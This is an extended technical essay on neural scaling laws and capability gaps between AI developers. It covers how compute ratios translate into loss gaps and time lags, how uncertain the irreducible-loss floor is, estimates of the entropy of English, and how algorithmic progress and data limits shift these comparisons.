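At 10²¹ FLOP, it would have been hard to tell which formula was right by measuring the gap between two real models, but at 10²⁷ FLOP, Kaplan's formula predicts a gap almost seven times the refit's. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and tokens and counted compute differently.

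Kaplan's absolute gap also tends to zero, but very slowly, and only because the formula has the total loss tend to zero, which can't be right. Halving the gap takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. For a tenfold compute lead to lower the loss by only 0.01 nats, the leader's total loss would have to be 0.08 nats, which means giving the correct next token a typical probability of 92%. No model could do that on ordinary text, because people don't write that predictably.

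A constant 12% is therefore a fair description of the range where the irreducible loss made little difference to the fit, but a poor forecast for budgets a million times larger.

### From a compute ratio to a time lag

The same lead can also be measured in time, and this needs neither E nor γ. Suppose both budgets grow g-fold every year. The follower has the leader's present budget once its own has grown r-fold, which takes T years, where g^T = r. Taking logarithms gives

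T = ln r / ln g.

When the follower reaches the leader's present compute, it also reaches the leader's present loss, because both developers are on the same curve. The lag is the same at every level of loss, however small the gap in nats has become.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. With g = 5 and r = 10, the lag is 2.30/1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. A ratio of 3 gives a lag of 8 months, and a ratio of 30 gives 25 months. Epoch's 90% interval for the growth rate is 4× to 6× a year, so the lag for a tenfold ratio ranges from 15 to 20 months.

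The lag explains why the absolute gap shrinks. The follower's loss today is what the leader's was 17 months ago, so the absolute gap is how much the leader's loss has fallen since. When compute grows 5× a year, the leader's reducible loss falls by 25% each year. Each year's improvement in nats is therefore 25% smaller than the last, and the gap shrinks at the same rate. It halves about every 2.4 years, while the follower stays 17 months behind.

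On a graph of reducible loss against time, with a logarithmic scale for the loss, the two developers' records are parallel straight lines sloping downwards. The vertical distance between the lines is the logarithm of the multiplicative gap, the horizontal distance is the lag, and both stay constant. On a linear scale, the same data form two curves that flatten out and seem to merge, although the horizontal distance between them is still 17 months.

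The horizontal distance doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, so the 17-month lag would hold under Kaplan's formula too, or under any formula in which more compute always means less loss. Someone who distrusts every published value of E can still use it. The lag does depend on how fast the follower's compute grows from now on, since that determines when the follower reaches the leader's current compute.

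That growth may slow. Epoch AI finds that the duration of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×, and a tenfold ratio would mean a lag of 22 months. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

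But the supply of chips is growing more slowly than training compute has grown. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, the lag would be two and a half years. The compute ratio would still be ten and the multiplicative gap would still be 1.51.

### Shared progress in algorithms

Better algorithms and data also lower the loss, and researchers often count them as extra compute. *Effective compute* is raw training compute multiplied by the gain from these improvements. If a new method makes each FLOP as useful as ten were before, and both developers adopt it at the same time, both move down one row in the table for a tenfold lead. The absolute gap falls by a third, and the multiplicative gap stays at 1.51. Epoch makes the same point in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, that a tenfold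 compute gap stays tenfold when an improvement helps both sides equally.

A steady flow of shared improvements does shorten the lag, because effective compute then grows faster than raw compute. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate, from earlier work by Ho and others, that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 2.8 a year. With raw compute growing 5× a year, effective compute grows 14×. The possible lags, in months, are:

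| Growth of both budgets per year | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (the growth rate of chip sales) | 14 | 30 | 45 |
| 5× (raw training compute since 2020) | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| 14× (with shared algorithmic progress) | 5 | 10 | 15 |

If the follower gets every improvement as soon as the leader does, the 14× row better estimates when it will match one of the leader's present models. The 5× row gives the time this would take with compute alone. A claim that one developer is "17 months behind" therefore needs a growth rate, and so does any estimate of a compute ratio from an observed lag.

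A lag exists even when neither developer raises its spending. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of falling costs. The *access effect* is that any given level of performance takes less investment each year, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that the same investment buys better performance each year for every developer, including the largest investor. In the paper's illustration with three developers, the largest investor reaches a new capability before the others can afford it, and has moved on to something better by the time a smaller investor reaches it.

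Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware improvements give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year. With a further 2.8× a year from algorithms, a constant budget buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year as it did the year before. If both budgets stay constant, the lag formula puts a developer that spends a tenth as much as its rival 20 months behind.

Epoch AI compared the best open models, which anyone can download, with the best models overall on its index of benchmark scores, and described the gap as a "constant-ish lag". We would expect a steady lag if the compute ratio were fixed, but this is a weak test because the comparison uses benchmark scores instead of loss, and Epoch found that the gap in training compute had grown over the same period.

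### How much the assumptions matter

Neither developer can know the optimal split between model size and data exactly. Besiroglu and colleagues found that at 10²⁶ FLOP or more, their refit was consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The refit's central estimate at that scale is about 16. If 16 is optimal, training on 40 would raise reducible loss by 1.3%, which 8% more compute would offset. Training on 4 would raise it by 3.1%, which 19% more compute would offset. These effects are small compared with that of a tenfold difference in compute. Near the optimum, the loss is insensitive to the split because more data mostly makes up for a smaller model, and a larger model mostly makes up for less data.

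The supply of text could matter more. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs that used fewer tokens than their collection contained, so their models were always learning from new text. For a leader with 10²⁸ FLOP, the refit's optimum is about 155 trillion tokens, compared with 50 trillion for a follower with a tenth of the compute. If the supply of new text fell between those two amounts, only the leader would run short, and its lead would shrink.

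If text ran out for both developers, the data term B/D^β would stop at the same value for both and act as a second floor on top of E. More compute could then only make the models larger, and Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when either model size or data grows while the other stays fixed. The follower's reducible loss would approach the leader's, and the multiplicative gap, which is supposed to stay constant, would shrink from 1.51 towards 1. The gap stays constant only if text, or some substitute for it, keeps growing with compute.

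The assumption that both developers stay on one unchanging curve is the hardest to defend. On such a curve, if compute grows at a steady rate, loss falls by less each year. But the OpenAI losses that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted began to fall faster in early 2026. Either OpenAI's compute began to grow much faster, or its methods improved and moved it to a lower curve. If its rivals made the same improvements at the same time, the multiplicative gap between them would not have changed. OpenAI's lead grew by more than the ratio of compute would suggest if it made them alone, but we can't tell from one company's losses which of these happened.

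## How well is the entropy floor known, and how much depends on it?

The multiplicative gap between two developers depends on the irreducible loss, E, but the time lag doesn't. The two published Chinchilla values for E, 1.69 and 1.82, are 0.12 nats apart. Under the refit, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has only 0.095 nats of reducible loss, so the uncertainty in E is larger than the quantity we are trying to compare.

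### How a curve fit produces a floor

E is the loss the fitted formula approaches as model size and data go to infinity, so it is always an extrapolation. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the Chinchilla runs from a chart whose colour scale goes no lower than 2.00 nats, 0.18 above their estimate of E. According to their fit, getting within 0.01 nats of E would take about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 6,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

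The two Chinchilla fits show that a low floor with a slowly falling curve can look much like a higher floor with a steeper curve over the range of the data. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that if their 240 runs were a random sample of DeepMind's and the original fit were correct, a difference in E this large would arise by chance about three times in a million. That is good evidence against 1.69 as the best value for those runs.

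The standard error of 0.03 on E comes from refitting the same formula to thousands of random resamples of the runs, so it measures how much E depends on which runs are in the data. It doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong at larger scales, so the uncertainty in E could be larger.

The estimated floor can depend a lot on the choice of formula. *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* (2016) reports an experiment with 20 collections of text in six languages, the largest 7.8 gigabytes. A compression program needed fewer bits per character the more text it had already processed. The researchers extrapolated this trend to an infinite amount of text, which gave entropy estimates about 20% below the values without extrapolation. A power law plus a constant didn't fit the trend well. A formula in which the *logarithm* of the bits per character follows a power law plus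 a constant fitted better and gave a lower floor.

### Images, where models nearly reached the floor

Some of the data Henighan and colleagues used were simple enough for a model to get close to the floor. They shrank photographs from the web to 8 × 8 pixels and treated each pixel's red, green and blue values as separate tokens, giving 192 per image. The fitted floor is 602 nats per image. By their formula, a model with a billion parameters has about 4 nats of reducible loss left, less than 1% of its total loss. The reducible loss followed the same power law even close to the floor, which is the best evidence that a power law plus a constant is the right kind of formula.

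For larger images, at 32 × 32 pixels, the floor is 6,806 nats per image, but getting within 1 nat of it would take 2.7 × 10²⁶ petaflop-days, or about 2 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. The floor for these images, as for text, is purely an extrapolation.

The team fitted the floor twice for each kind of data, once from a plot of loss against compute and once from a plot against model size. If the constant is really the entropy of the data, the two should agree:

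| Data | Floor from compute (nats per token) | Floor from model size (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 3.12 |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 2.20 |
| Images, compressed to 16 × 16 codes | 4.09 | 3.99 |
| Images, compressed to 32 × 32 codes | 3.17 | 3.07 |
| Video | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.28 |

They agree almost exactly for the plain images. For the compressed images they differ by 0.10 nats, nearly as much as the two Chinchilla fits do.

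The mathematics problems are the clearest case of a fitted constant that isn't the entropy. The loss there counts only the tokens of the answer, and a problem in algebra or arithmetic has a definite answer, so the true entropy should be close to zero. The fitted floors are 0.14 and 0.28. The test problems were harder than the ones in training, and a model could train forever on the easier ones without learning to solve them. The constant then includes whatever errors are left. (The team adds that weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, may have distorted the compute fit.)

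For language, even the losses of GPT-3 didn't bend enough to give a meaningful estimate.

### Estimates for English text

Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, estimated the entropy of English by having a person guess a text one letter at a time, trying again until each letter was right. Given the preceding 100 letters, the person guessed right on the first try 80% of the time.

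Shannon used the number of guesses for each letter to set limits on the entropy. An identical twin of the guesser could reconstruct the text from these numbers alone, so they contain all the information in the letters, and their entropy gives an upper limit of 1.3 bits per letter. A second formula gave a lower limit of 0.6 bits. Shannon warned that the sampling error was considerable and that the proof of the lower limit assumed an ideal guesser. He added that such figures become "more erratic and uncertain" over paragraphs and chapters, and depend more on the type of text.

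Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, report that Shannon's only subject was his wife. They repeated the experiment online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their upper limit was 1.41 bits per character with about 70 characters of context, and 1.22 when extrapolated to unlimited context. They also describe an experiment in which Cover and King had people bet on the next letter instead of guessing it. Bets by two subjects on passages from a psychology book gave estimates of 1.26 and 1.30 bits. Automatic methods from before neural networks gave higher estimates. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists 1.46 bits from data compression and 1.77 from matching repeated strings.

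To compare these with E, we have to convert bits per character into nats per token. One bit is 0.693 nats, and Kaplan and colleagues counted 4.3 characters per token in their web text, so one bit per character is about 2.98 nats per token.

| Estimate | Bits per character | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's limits, 100 letters of context | 0.6 to 1.3 | 1.8 to 3.9 |
| Betting on the next letter, two subjects | 1.26 to 1.30 | 3.8 to 3.9 |
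| Guessing by 683 people, extrapolated | 1.22 | 3.6 |
| Data compression | 1.46 | 4.4 |
| Kaplan's conjecture | 0.57 | 1.7 |
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.57 | 1.69 |
| Chinchilla refit | 0.61 | 1.82 |

The conversion is rough, because the guessing experiments used only 26 capital letters and a space, and the Chinchilla models used other tokens. Still, the human estimates are about twice the fitted floors, and they can't be the floor for a language model, because models already do better. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 nats converts to 0.66 bits per character. A person guessing from a hundred letters has much less information than a model trained on a large part of the web and given several pages of the text.

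### Kaplan's 1.7 nats

The table's value for Kaplan's conjecture comes from a contradiction that the team noticed in its own laws. In the compute law, loss falls as C^−0.050. But under the team's recommended split of compute, the amount of text grows only as C^0.26, so the data law allows loss to fall only as about C^−0.025. The two curves cross at some budget, and beyond it the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

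Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10⁴ petaflop-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. The laws had to break down at or before that point. They also conjectured that a model there would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats per token a rough estimate of the entropy of text.

They called these numbers highly uncertain, and repeating the calculation with the rounded constants printed in the paper moves the crossing to about 10⁵ petaflop-days and 1.5 nats.

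The conjecture looks weaker now than it did in 2020, because developers have trained models with several hundred times that much compute and OpenAI's published losses were still falling in 2026. Its premise was also wrong, since Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of text should grow as the square root of compute. At that rate, the law for data has loss falling as C^−0.048, and the two curves hardly converge. The agreement between Kaplan's 1.7 and the original Chinchilla fit's 1.69 is probably a coincidence.

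### The floor changes with the text, the tokens and the context

Even a perfect measurement of E would apply only to one kind of text, one tokenizer, and one context length.

Token length is the easiest difference to correct for. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used a model whose tokens average 4.79 characters on web text. If the entropy per character stays the same, going from 4.3 to 4.79 characters per token raises a floor of 1.82 nats per token to 2.02. Every loss on that text and the absolute gap also rise by 11%, while the multiplicative gap doesn't change.

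The kind of text makes a larger difference. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit, with lower values for children's stories and higher ones for poetry. We therefore can't infer the floor for OpenAI's held-out code from a value of E fitted to DeepMind's mixture of text.

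Context is the hardest factor to handle, because the floor may keep falling as a model sees more of the preceding text. Scheibner and colleagues tested this with four openly available models. On web pages, the loss per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, which was as far as they could measure. Three of the models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, so the decline is probably a property of the text. On poems, the loss seemed to level off.

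Kaplan's models had a context of at most 1,024 tokens, and their loss is an average over all positions, including the first few, where there is almost no preceding text to predict from. A model with a whole book in its context has a lower floor on the last chapter than one with only the current page.

With unlimited context, the floor might be zero. Hilberg proposed this in 1990 after re-examining Shannon's data, and Scheibner and colleagues find their results consistent with it, though the decline is much slower than Hilberg's formula suggests. Long texts would still contain new information, but the amount would grow more slowly than the length. *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* concludes that the entropy is positive, but it relies on a formula that approaches a positive number whatever the data are, so the fit could never have given exactly zero.

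Scheibner and colleagues also consider a less extreme explanation, in which the reader identifies a text's hidden theme more and more precisely. Once the theme was known, the remaining entropy would have to be less than half a bit per character, or 1.66 nats per token at 4.79 characters per token. This is lower than either Chinchilla floor. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, object that these measurements used text from different sources than the models' training data, so the losses needn't converge to the entropy of the training text.

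*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* gives a more general account of context, in which the floor for a task is the entropy of the output given the input. Extra context can lower this floor but can't raise it. It can remove only the uncertainty due to information that exists but is missing from the input. A retrieved document may settle the answer to a factual question, but if someone asks for a poem, part of the uncertainty is a matter of taste, and no document will remove it.

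The same paper derives a scaling law in which the loss above the floor depends on whichever is scarcer, model size or data, instead of on the sum of two terms. The two versions agree when compute is split optimally. Most of the Chinchilla runs did not use the optimal split, because the team varied model size at each compute budget, so fitting the first version to them could give a different E.

### Can theory supply the number?

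A theory that derived the floor from the structure of language would remove the need to extrapolate. Zhong and colleagues come closest to one. They picture a text as a tree in which the whole divides into at most K parts, each part divides again, and so on down to single tokens. If every way of dividing is equally likely, the number of possible trees grows exponentially with the length of the text, and the entropy per token depends only on K. With K = 4, the entropy is about 2.5 nats per token, close to the 2.56 they measured with Llama on the Reddit stories.

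They had a language model divide the stories into meaningful parts, and chose K = 4 because it best described the sizes of those parts, not because it matched the loss. But 2.56 is one model's loss, which is an upper limit on the entropy, and a better model would score lower. Agreement to within 0.06 nats is impressive for a theory with one adjustable number, but it isn't precise enough to determine how much reducible loss a frontier model has left.

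Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent for data instead of the floor. Their theory needs two measurements of a text. One is how fast the uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer, and the other is how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. With P training tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about 1/√P, so a model can learn to use context only up to a certain distance. More data extends that distance, and the loss falls accordingly. The predicted exponent is the first rate divided by twice the second:

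- For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it is 0.325/(2 × 0.88) = 0.185.
- For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it is 0.265/(2 × 0.94) = 0.141.

Both predicted exponents matched the learning curves of small models the team trained, without further adjustment. They are well below the refit's β of 0.37, but they aren't directly comparable with it, because the theory describes the loss above a floor, while the team rescaled and plotted the total loss, which always falls proportionally more slowly. The tests also covered only a few tens of tokens of useful context. So the theory may explain why there is a power law, but it doesn't yet give a value for E.

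*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers a reason for the slow decline that Scheibner and colleagues found. In its model of randomly generated grammars, a reader starts out uncertain which grammar produced the text and becomes gradually less uncertain as the text goes on. The paper's comparison with Scheibner's results uses points read off the published curves, with noise of about ±0.02 bits per character. That is about ±0.06 nats per token, which is more than the gap in loss that the refit predicts for a tenfold compute lead at 10²⁵ FLOP.

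### What an error in the floor does to the gap

Consider two models on the refit's curve, a follower trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and a leader with 10²⁵. Their losses are 1.960 and 1.912 nats, so the absolute gap is 0.048. The multiplicative gap is

1 + (absolute gap) / (leader's loss − E).

If we keep the two measured losses and change only the floor, we get:

| True floor, E | Leader's reducible loss | Follower's reducible loss | Multiplicative gap |
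|---|---|---|---|
| 1.847 (one standard error higher) | 0.065 | 0.113 | 1.74 |
| 1.817 (refit) | 0.095 | 0.143 | 1.51 |
| 1.787 (one standard error lower) | 0.125 | 0.173 | 1.39 |
| 1.767 (0.05 lower) | 0.145 | 0.193 | 1.33 |
| 1.693 (original fit) | 0.218 | 0.266 | 1.22 |

If the true floor is only 0.05 nats below the refit's value, the follower has 33% more reducible loss than the leader, not 51%. Someone who used γ = 0.178 to infer the compute ratio would then get 5 instead of 10. If the floor is one standard error above the refit's value, they would get 23.

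The last row combines the original fit's floor with losses from the refit's curve, so its gap is smaller than the 1.43 that the original fit gives for a tenfold lead. Taking E from one fit and the losses or exponent from another is an easy mistake, and it can change the result more than choosing one fit over the other does.

The same error in E matters more as models improve. Suppose the refit is exactly right and the compute ratio stays at ten, so the true multiplicative gap is always 1.51. An analyst who uses the wrong floor would calculate:

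| Leader's compute (FLOP) | Floor 0.05 too low | Correct floor | Floor 0.03 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.54 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.74 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.23 | 1.51 | 2.82 |

Even though the true multiplicative gap is constant, the follower seems to be catching up if the estimated floor E is too low, and falling further behind if it is too high. The analyst could look for the value of E that keeps the gap constant, but that assumes what the gap was supposed to test.

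Measured losses set an upper limit on E, since no model's average loss on enough text can be below the entropy of that text, but they set no lower limit. The evidence on context suggests that the floor for models that read long texts is lower than the fitted values. A multiplicative gap calculated with the refit's floor is therefore more likely to be too large than too small.

The absolute gap avoids all this because E cancels, so it is 0.048 nats in every row of the first table. It needs accurate measurements, since an error of 0.01 nats in either loss changes it by a fifth. E also cancels only for models that already exist. Forecasting the gap for untrained models requires the whole fitted curve, and the two Chinchilla fits give different forecasts. For the same tenfold lead at 10²⁵ FLOP, the refit gives 0.048 nats and the original gives 0.062.

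## What if the ratio drifts, or the two developers are not on the same curve?

The multiplicative gap stays at r^γ only while the compute ratio is constant, both developers get the same loss from the same compute, and both have enough text to train on.

### A leader whose budget grows faster

In their *Meek Models* paper, Gundlach and colleagues compare a frontier developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both start with $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ FLOP at the paper's rate of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The loss follows a rounded version of the original Chinchilla fit:

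L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

Both developers gain 1.4× a year from hardware and 2.8× from algorithms, so the follower's effective compute grows 3.92× a year. The leader also increases its spending about 3.6× a year, so its effective compute grows 14× a year.

Call the follower's yearly growth factor a and the leader's b. Both start with R₀ = 0.85 nats of reducible loss, so after t years

absolute gap = R₀ × (a^(−γt) − b^(−γt)), and

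multiplicative gap = (b/a)^(γt).

With a = 3.92, b = 14 and γ = 0.155, this gives:

| Year | Compute ratio | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Absolute gap | Multiplicative gap | Follower's lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
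| 15 | 200 million | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 19 | 7.2 |

The absolute gap rises to 0.20 nats and then falls. Each year the follower removes 19% of its reducible loss and the leader removes 34%. They start with the same reducible loss, so the leader improves by more nats at first. Later the leader has so little left that 34% of it is less than 19% of the follower's.

The peak comes when the two yearly improvements are equal. Setting the derivative of the absolute gap to zero gives (b/a)^(γt) = ln b / ln a, and so

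t = ln(ln b / ln a) / (γ × ln(b/a)) = 0.658 / 0.197 = 3.3 years.

The starting budget doesn't appear in this formula, but it sets the year to count from. Gundlach and colleagues treat $1,000 as a state-of-the-art budget for 2017, which puts the peak in 2020. GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so the peak for a follower with that budget comes in 2022. The Epoch AI refit's exponent of 0.178 shortens the time to the peak to 2.9 years. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.057, the paper gives about ten years, but the formula gives 9.1, which puts the $1,000 developer's peak in 2026.

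The multiplicative gap grows by 22% a year without limit, doubling every three and a half years. The lag also grows, by almost six months a year, because in year t the follower has the effective compute that the leader had in year 0.52t. The paper concludes that even companies that scale exponentially faster will eventually have little advantage in capabilities. That conclusion depends on measuring the advantage by the difference in loss.

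No leader could keep this up for long. By year 15 it would be spending $200 billion on a single training run, and by year 20 over $100 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy. Gundlach and colleagues also modeled investment growth slowing or stopping after five years, and found that this made little difference to the gap in loss. If the leader's spending stops growing in year 5, the absolute gap in year 10 is 0.064 nats instead of 0.088. The multiplicative gap stays at 2.7 instead of reaching 7.2, because the compute ratio is fixed from year 5.

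The paper also considers users who only want to run a model, not train one. It estimates that the largest model a fixed budget can run grows 9× a year. Under compute-optimal training, a model nine times larger takes about 81 times the training compute, so these users move up the curve much faster than the leader. Before long they can afford to run the best existing model, and the gap is zero if the model's owner lets them use it.

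### When one developer has better methods

Suppose the leader has a secret method that makes each FLOP as effective as m FLOP were before. Its effective compute is then m × r times the follower's, and

multiplicative gap = (m × r)^γ.

Under the refit, a leader with ten times the compute and a secret worth a factor of 3 in compute has the same advantage as one with thirty times the compute, a multiplicative gap of 1.83. If the follower has the secret instead, the effective compute ratio drops to 3.3, and if the follower's secret is worth a factor of 10, the lead disappears.

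Algorithmic secrets usually leak. If algorithms improve 2.8× a year and the follower gets each improvement a year late, m stays at 2.8. The multiplicative gap then stays at 1.81 instead of 1.51, and if raw compute grows 5× a year, the follower is 15 months behind instead of 10. The fixed-ratio result therefore still holds when the delay in copying is steady, but with a larger ratio.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated m for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. Improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold over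 the period. Even within one developer, after adjusting for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

I wouldn't put 60 into the formula, because these factors describe test scores and so include fine-tuning and choices of training data that may do little for the loss. Mertens and colleagues also find that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the top models of the first and last periods, enough to outweigh any developer's secret techniques. The 80–90% figure doesn't carry over to two rivals whose compute differs by a factor of ten, because the spread between models from the same developer is already larger than that.

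A recent disclosure is another reason for caution about raw compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model, is at least five times as much.

We can't calculate m from the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

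The shapes do suggest that improvements reach different developers at different times. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026, and *gw's Shortform* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts, attributes this to two years of research being applied to a model all at once, after a long failure to scale up pretraining. If so, OpenAI's effective compute jumped without any sudden discovery. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, finds that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. That looks like one improvement reaching two developers more than a year apart. However, the index also reflects reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence about pretraining loss.

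### Methods that work better at larger scale

A multiplier m shifts the loss curve without changing its slope. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, report that the biggest improvement of the past decade changed the slope as well. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older type of neural network that transformers replaced in language modelling. They trained models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters on web text, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute:

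- LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

If the leader and the follower have different exponents, γ_L and γ_F, and different coefficients, K_L and K_F, then

multiplicative gap = (K_F / K_L) × r^(γ_F) × C^(γ_L − γ_F),

where C is the leader's compute. The gap now depends on C. Take a follower that still uses LSTMs and has just as much compute as the leader. By these fits it has 20% more reducible loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 118% more at 10²⁶. The ratio of their budgets is 1 throughout, and yet the multiplicative gap keeps growing.

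A better method can widen the gap between two developers even when both adopt it, because the one with more compute gains more from it. With a tenfold compute ratio, two developers using LSTMs have a multiplicative gap of 10^0.067, or 1.17. Once both switch to transformers, it is 10^0.093, or 1.24. With LSTMs, a gap that large would take a 24-fold compute ratio. After the switch, the gap stays constant at its new value.

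Most of the other changes were small and worked equally well at every scale. Undoing four later improvements to the transformer lowered its exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, and all the improvements the team tested together gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale. Extrapolating to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team estimates a total gain of 3,360×. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352 and the correction of Kaplan's split between model size and data for another factor of 3.7, and both gains grow with compute.

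That is a long extrapolation from models this small. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485× or 35,860×, even with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held at its measured value. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the earlier study that is the source of the 2.8× a year figure, credited the transformer with a gain of only about 7×, or 20% of the progress over nine years on a logarithmic scale. I am convinced that the advantage of transformers grows, because the experiments measured it directly, but I am not convinced by the size of the total gain.

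It also casts doubt on the growth model in *Meek Models*, where a developer with $1,000 gets the full 2.8× a year. Some of that apparent progress may come from the growth of frontier budgets. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of training mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network on each token, with more compute every year. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers.

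Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 review, uses this work to estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the frontier from 2017 to 2025, but only every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all the progress at fixed compute came from the transformer. The review says the gain from mixture-of-experts models probably isn't constant either. It cites one estimate of 7× at 10²² FLOP and another of 20× at 10²⁰. The estimates differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

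A doubling every 13 months is about 1.9× a year. If the $1,000 developer gets 1.9× a year from algorithms while the leader still gets 2.8×, the absolute gap peaks at 0.30 nats after 3.9 years, instead of 0.20 nats after 3.3 years. In year 10 it is 0.17 nats, about twice the original figure for that year. The gap still tends to zero, but much more slowly.

### When the text runs out

If text runs out, the data term B/D^β becomes a second floor. Suppose the world's supply is 16 trillion tokens, about what the refit recommends for a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP. The data term then stops at 0.031 nats for any developer with more compute than that, and the leader with ten times the compute sees its advantage shrink on both measures:

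| Leader's compute (FLOP) | Leader's reducible loss | Follower's reducible loss | Absolute gap | Multiplicative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0.063 | 0.095 | 0.032 | 1.51 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.045 | 0.063 | 0.018 | 1.39 |
| 10²⁸ | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.008 | 1.21 |
| 10²⁹ | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 1.11 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 1.05 |

With unlimited text, the last column would be 1.51 in every row.

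Whether the leader has really lost its relative advantage depends on which part of the loss counts as reducible. By the usual definition, the last 0.031 nats are reducible, because more data could still remove them. But if no more data exists, compute can remove only the model-size term. All extra compute now goes into model size, so that term falls with exponent α instead of γ, and the follower's term is always 10^0.3478 = 2.23 times the leader's. An analyst who fitted a floor to runs that all used the same 16 trillion tokens would include the 0.031 nats in that floor, and would therefore find a large, constant multiplicative gap.

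If the leader has text that the follower lacks, the difference in loss can be permanent, whereas with only a fixed compute ratio it shrinks toward zero. For example, if the leader has 32 trillion tokens and the follower has 16 trillion, the leader's reducible loss can't fall below 0.024 nats and the follower's can't fall below 0.031, however much compute they add. As both add compute, the multiplicative gap tends to 2^0.3658, or 1.29, and the absolute gap tends to 0.007 nats.

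Developers can stretch their supply by repeating text or having a model rewrite it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much this helps. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, plus up to 120 billion that were repeats or paraphrases. Their formula replaces D in the data term with

D + ηD′,

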